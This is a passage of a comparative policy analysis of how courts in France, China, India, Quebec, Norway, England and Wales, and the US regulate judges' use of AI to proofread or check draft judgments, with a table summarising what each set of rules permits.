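Lee, a Canadian lawyer, bases her objection to AI in judging on the constitutional right to an independent and impartial tribunal. Judges must decide free of outside influence, and she finds it strange to bring a system with opaque reasoning into that process. Her argument goes too far when applied to a private proofreading tool, which has no power over the judge, but it is much stronger against alerts that reach someone who decides on judges' promotions.

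France has gone furthest in protecting judges from comparison. A 2019 law prohibits reusing the identity data of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyze, compare or predict their professional practices. Violators face up to five years in prison. The Constitutional Council upheld the ban, reasoning that such profiling could expose judges to pressure or help litigants choose a favorable court.

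A checker that compared a 39-month sentence with a pool of sentences that didn't identify the judges would probably be lawful in France. Gong's proposed report on an individual judge's biases would be much riskier, at least if its builders used judgments that named the judge. It is less clear how the ban applies to a court's own internal records, because legislators were mainly concerned with published decisions. A serious drawback of the law is that the same ban in the United States would make it unsafe for researchers to publish asylum grant rates for named judges, as TRAC does.

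China's rules give judges less protection from their superiors. Under the Supreme People's Court's 2022 opinion on AI, only judges may decide cases, and they are responsible for the result. But the opinion does not prevent supervisors from seeing a judge's alerts. The Chinese constitution protects the independence of courts but not of individual judges, so a court leader who questions a judge's draft is not obviously interfering from outside. An American or English judge would probably see such questioning as improper pressure.

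The Kerala High Court's 2025 policy requires trial courts in the Indian state to record each use of AI, including the tool and how a person verified the result. Such a record could show that a judge had checked the citations without storing the judge's first view of what the sentence should be. It would be less useful to researchers studying whether alerts were harsher on some defendants, because they would also need the provisional decisions.

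### Which rules allow a check of a finished draft?

The table applies some recent rules and proposals to two kinds of second opinion. Several entries are interpretations, because the rules do not mention second opinions by name.

| Rules or proposal | Check on language or citations | Check on reasoning or outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Quebec guidelines, 2026 | No, if a generative tool receives the draft | No |
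| Norwegian court administration's draft | Yes | Consistency only |
| Norwegian bar's response, 2026 | Perhaps, once the judge has finished | Probably not |
| England and Wales | Yes, with a secure tool | Consistency, but AI legal analysis is discouraged |
| Kerala policy, 2025 | Yes, with an approved tool | No |
| US federal interim guidance, 2025 | Yes | Possibly, subject to local rules |

Quebec's guidelines are the strictest, although they are formally only recommendations. Judges should not use generative AI if the purpose or effect is to determine the outcome, assess credibility, interpret disputed facts or formulate reasons. They may use it to correct the language of texts they have written, except draft judgments. A separate section on confidentiality advises judges not to give such drafts to an AI tool at all. Birss's habit of checking his judgments with Copilot would therefore go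 against these guidelines.

A Quebec judge may use generative AI to locate information in a specified document, so the judge could apparently upload a published precedent, ask where a quotation appears, and then confirm it in the original. The guidelines cover only generative AI, so they don't apply to a citation database or a simple statistical model that calculates a deviation score, even though the score could influence sentencing far more than using generative AI to correct punctuation would.

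Part of the ban may be temporary, because the courts attribute their caution partly to the lack of an approved, secure tool and plan to revise the guidelines as technology changes. A secure tool could remove the confidentiality objection to proofreading a draft, but not the objection to using AI to assess evidence or reasons. An optional checklist at the end of the guidelines includes whether the judge formed an analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of that analysis. This is very close to recording a provisional decision, although the guidelines allow generative AI to check almost nothing afterward.

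The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) describes a trial in which 22 volunteer judges used nine tools, including one that corrected legal citations. The designers set the tools to refuse requests to help decide a case, draft a judgment or interpret legal texts. Of the 19 judges who answered the final survey, 84% said the tools were useful and did not harm their autonomy or judgment. This is weak evidence about automation bias, because people who defer too much often do not notice it. In Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026), Dmitry Shniger criticizes the province's later guidelines for listing prohibitions without explaining how judges can use the technology properly.

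Norway may take a more permissive approach. Gräsberg (2026) reported in *Norska advokatsamfundet om AI* that the court administration's draft guidance would allow proofreading, consistency checks and draft summaries of the facts. The Norwegian bar association responded in October with a warning about automation bias. It fears that a well-written and apparently balanced AI draft could frame the judge's analysis even if the judge meant to use it only as a tool. It opposes using AI to weigh evidence, apply the law or justify the result, and wants clear requirements that courts' use of AI be transparent and traceable.

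The bar mainly worries about AI that writes before the judge does. It is open to help with language, structure or proofreading once the judge has completed the text. It might also accept a check that flags two conflicting dates. A check that flags the sentence imposed as inconsistent with the judge's account of the crime would be harder to reconcile with the bar's position, because the judge would have to reconsider how the law applies to the facts.

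In England and Wales, the judiciary's guidance of October 2025 does not recommend AI for legal research or legal analysis, but accepts it as a secondary tool for tasks such as summarizing text. Judges remain personally responsible for everything they issue. Birss's search for internal inconsistencies fits within the guidance if he decides what each one means, but asking Copilot whether 39 months was the right sentence would be legal analysis. The Kerala policy is stricter. It forbids trial judges to use AI to reach any finding, order or judgment, and limits them to approved tools. A judge there could not safely change a sentence because of a model's opinion, even after first choosing the sentence without AI.

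The US federal courts leave more to local choice. In July 2025, their Administrative Office issued interim guidance that permits experiments with AI. The office's director, Robert Conrad, described the guidance in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley that October, after the withdrawn rulings in New Jersey and Mississippi. The guidance cautions judges against delegating core functions such as deciding cases, and recommends that they verify AI output and consider whether to disclose its use. It also encourages each court to adopt its own policy. One district might therefore allow judges to ask an LLM to criticize a finished draft while the next forbids it, and a defendant might have to read both courts' policies to find out.
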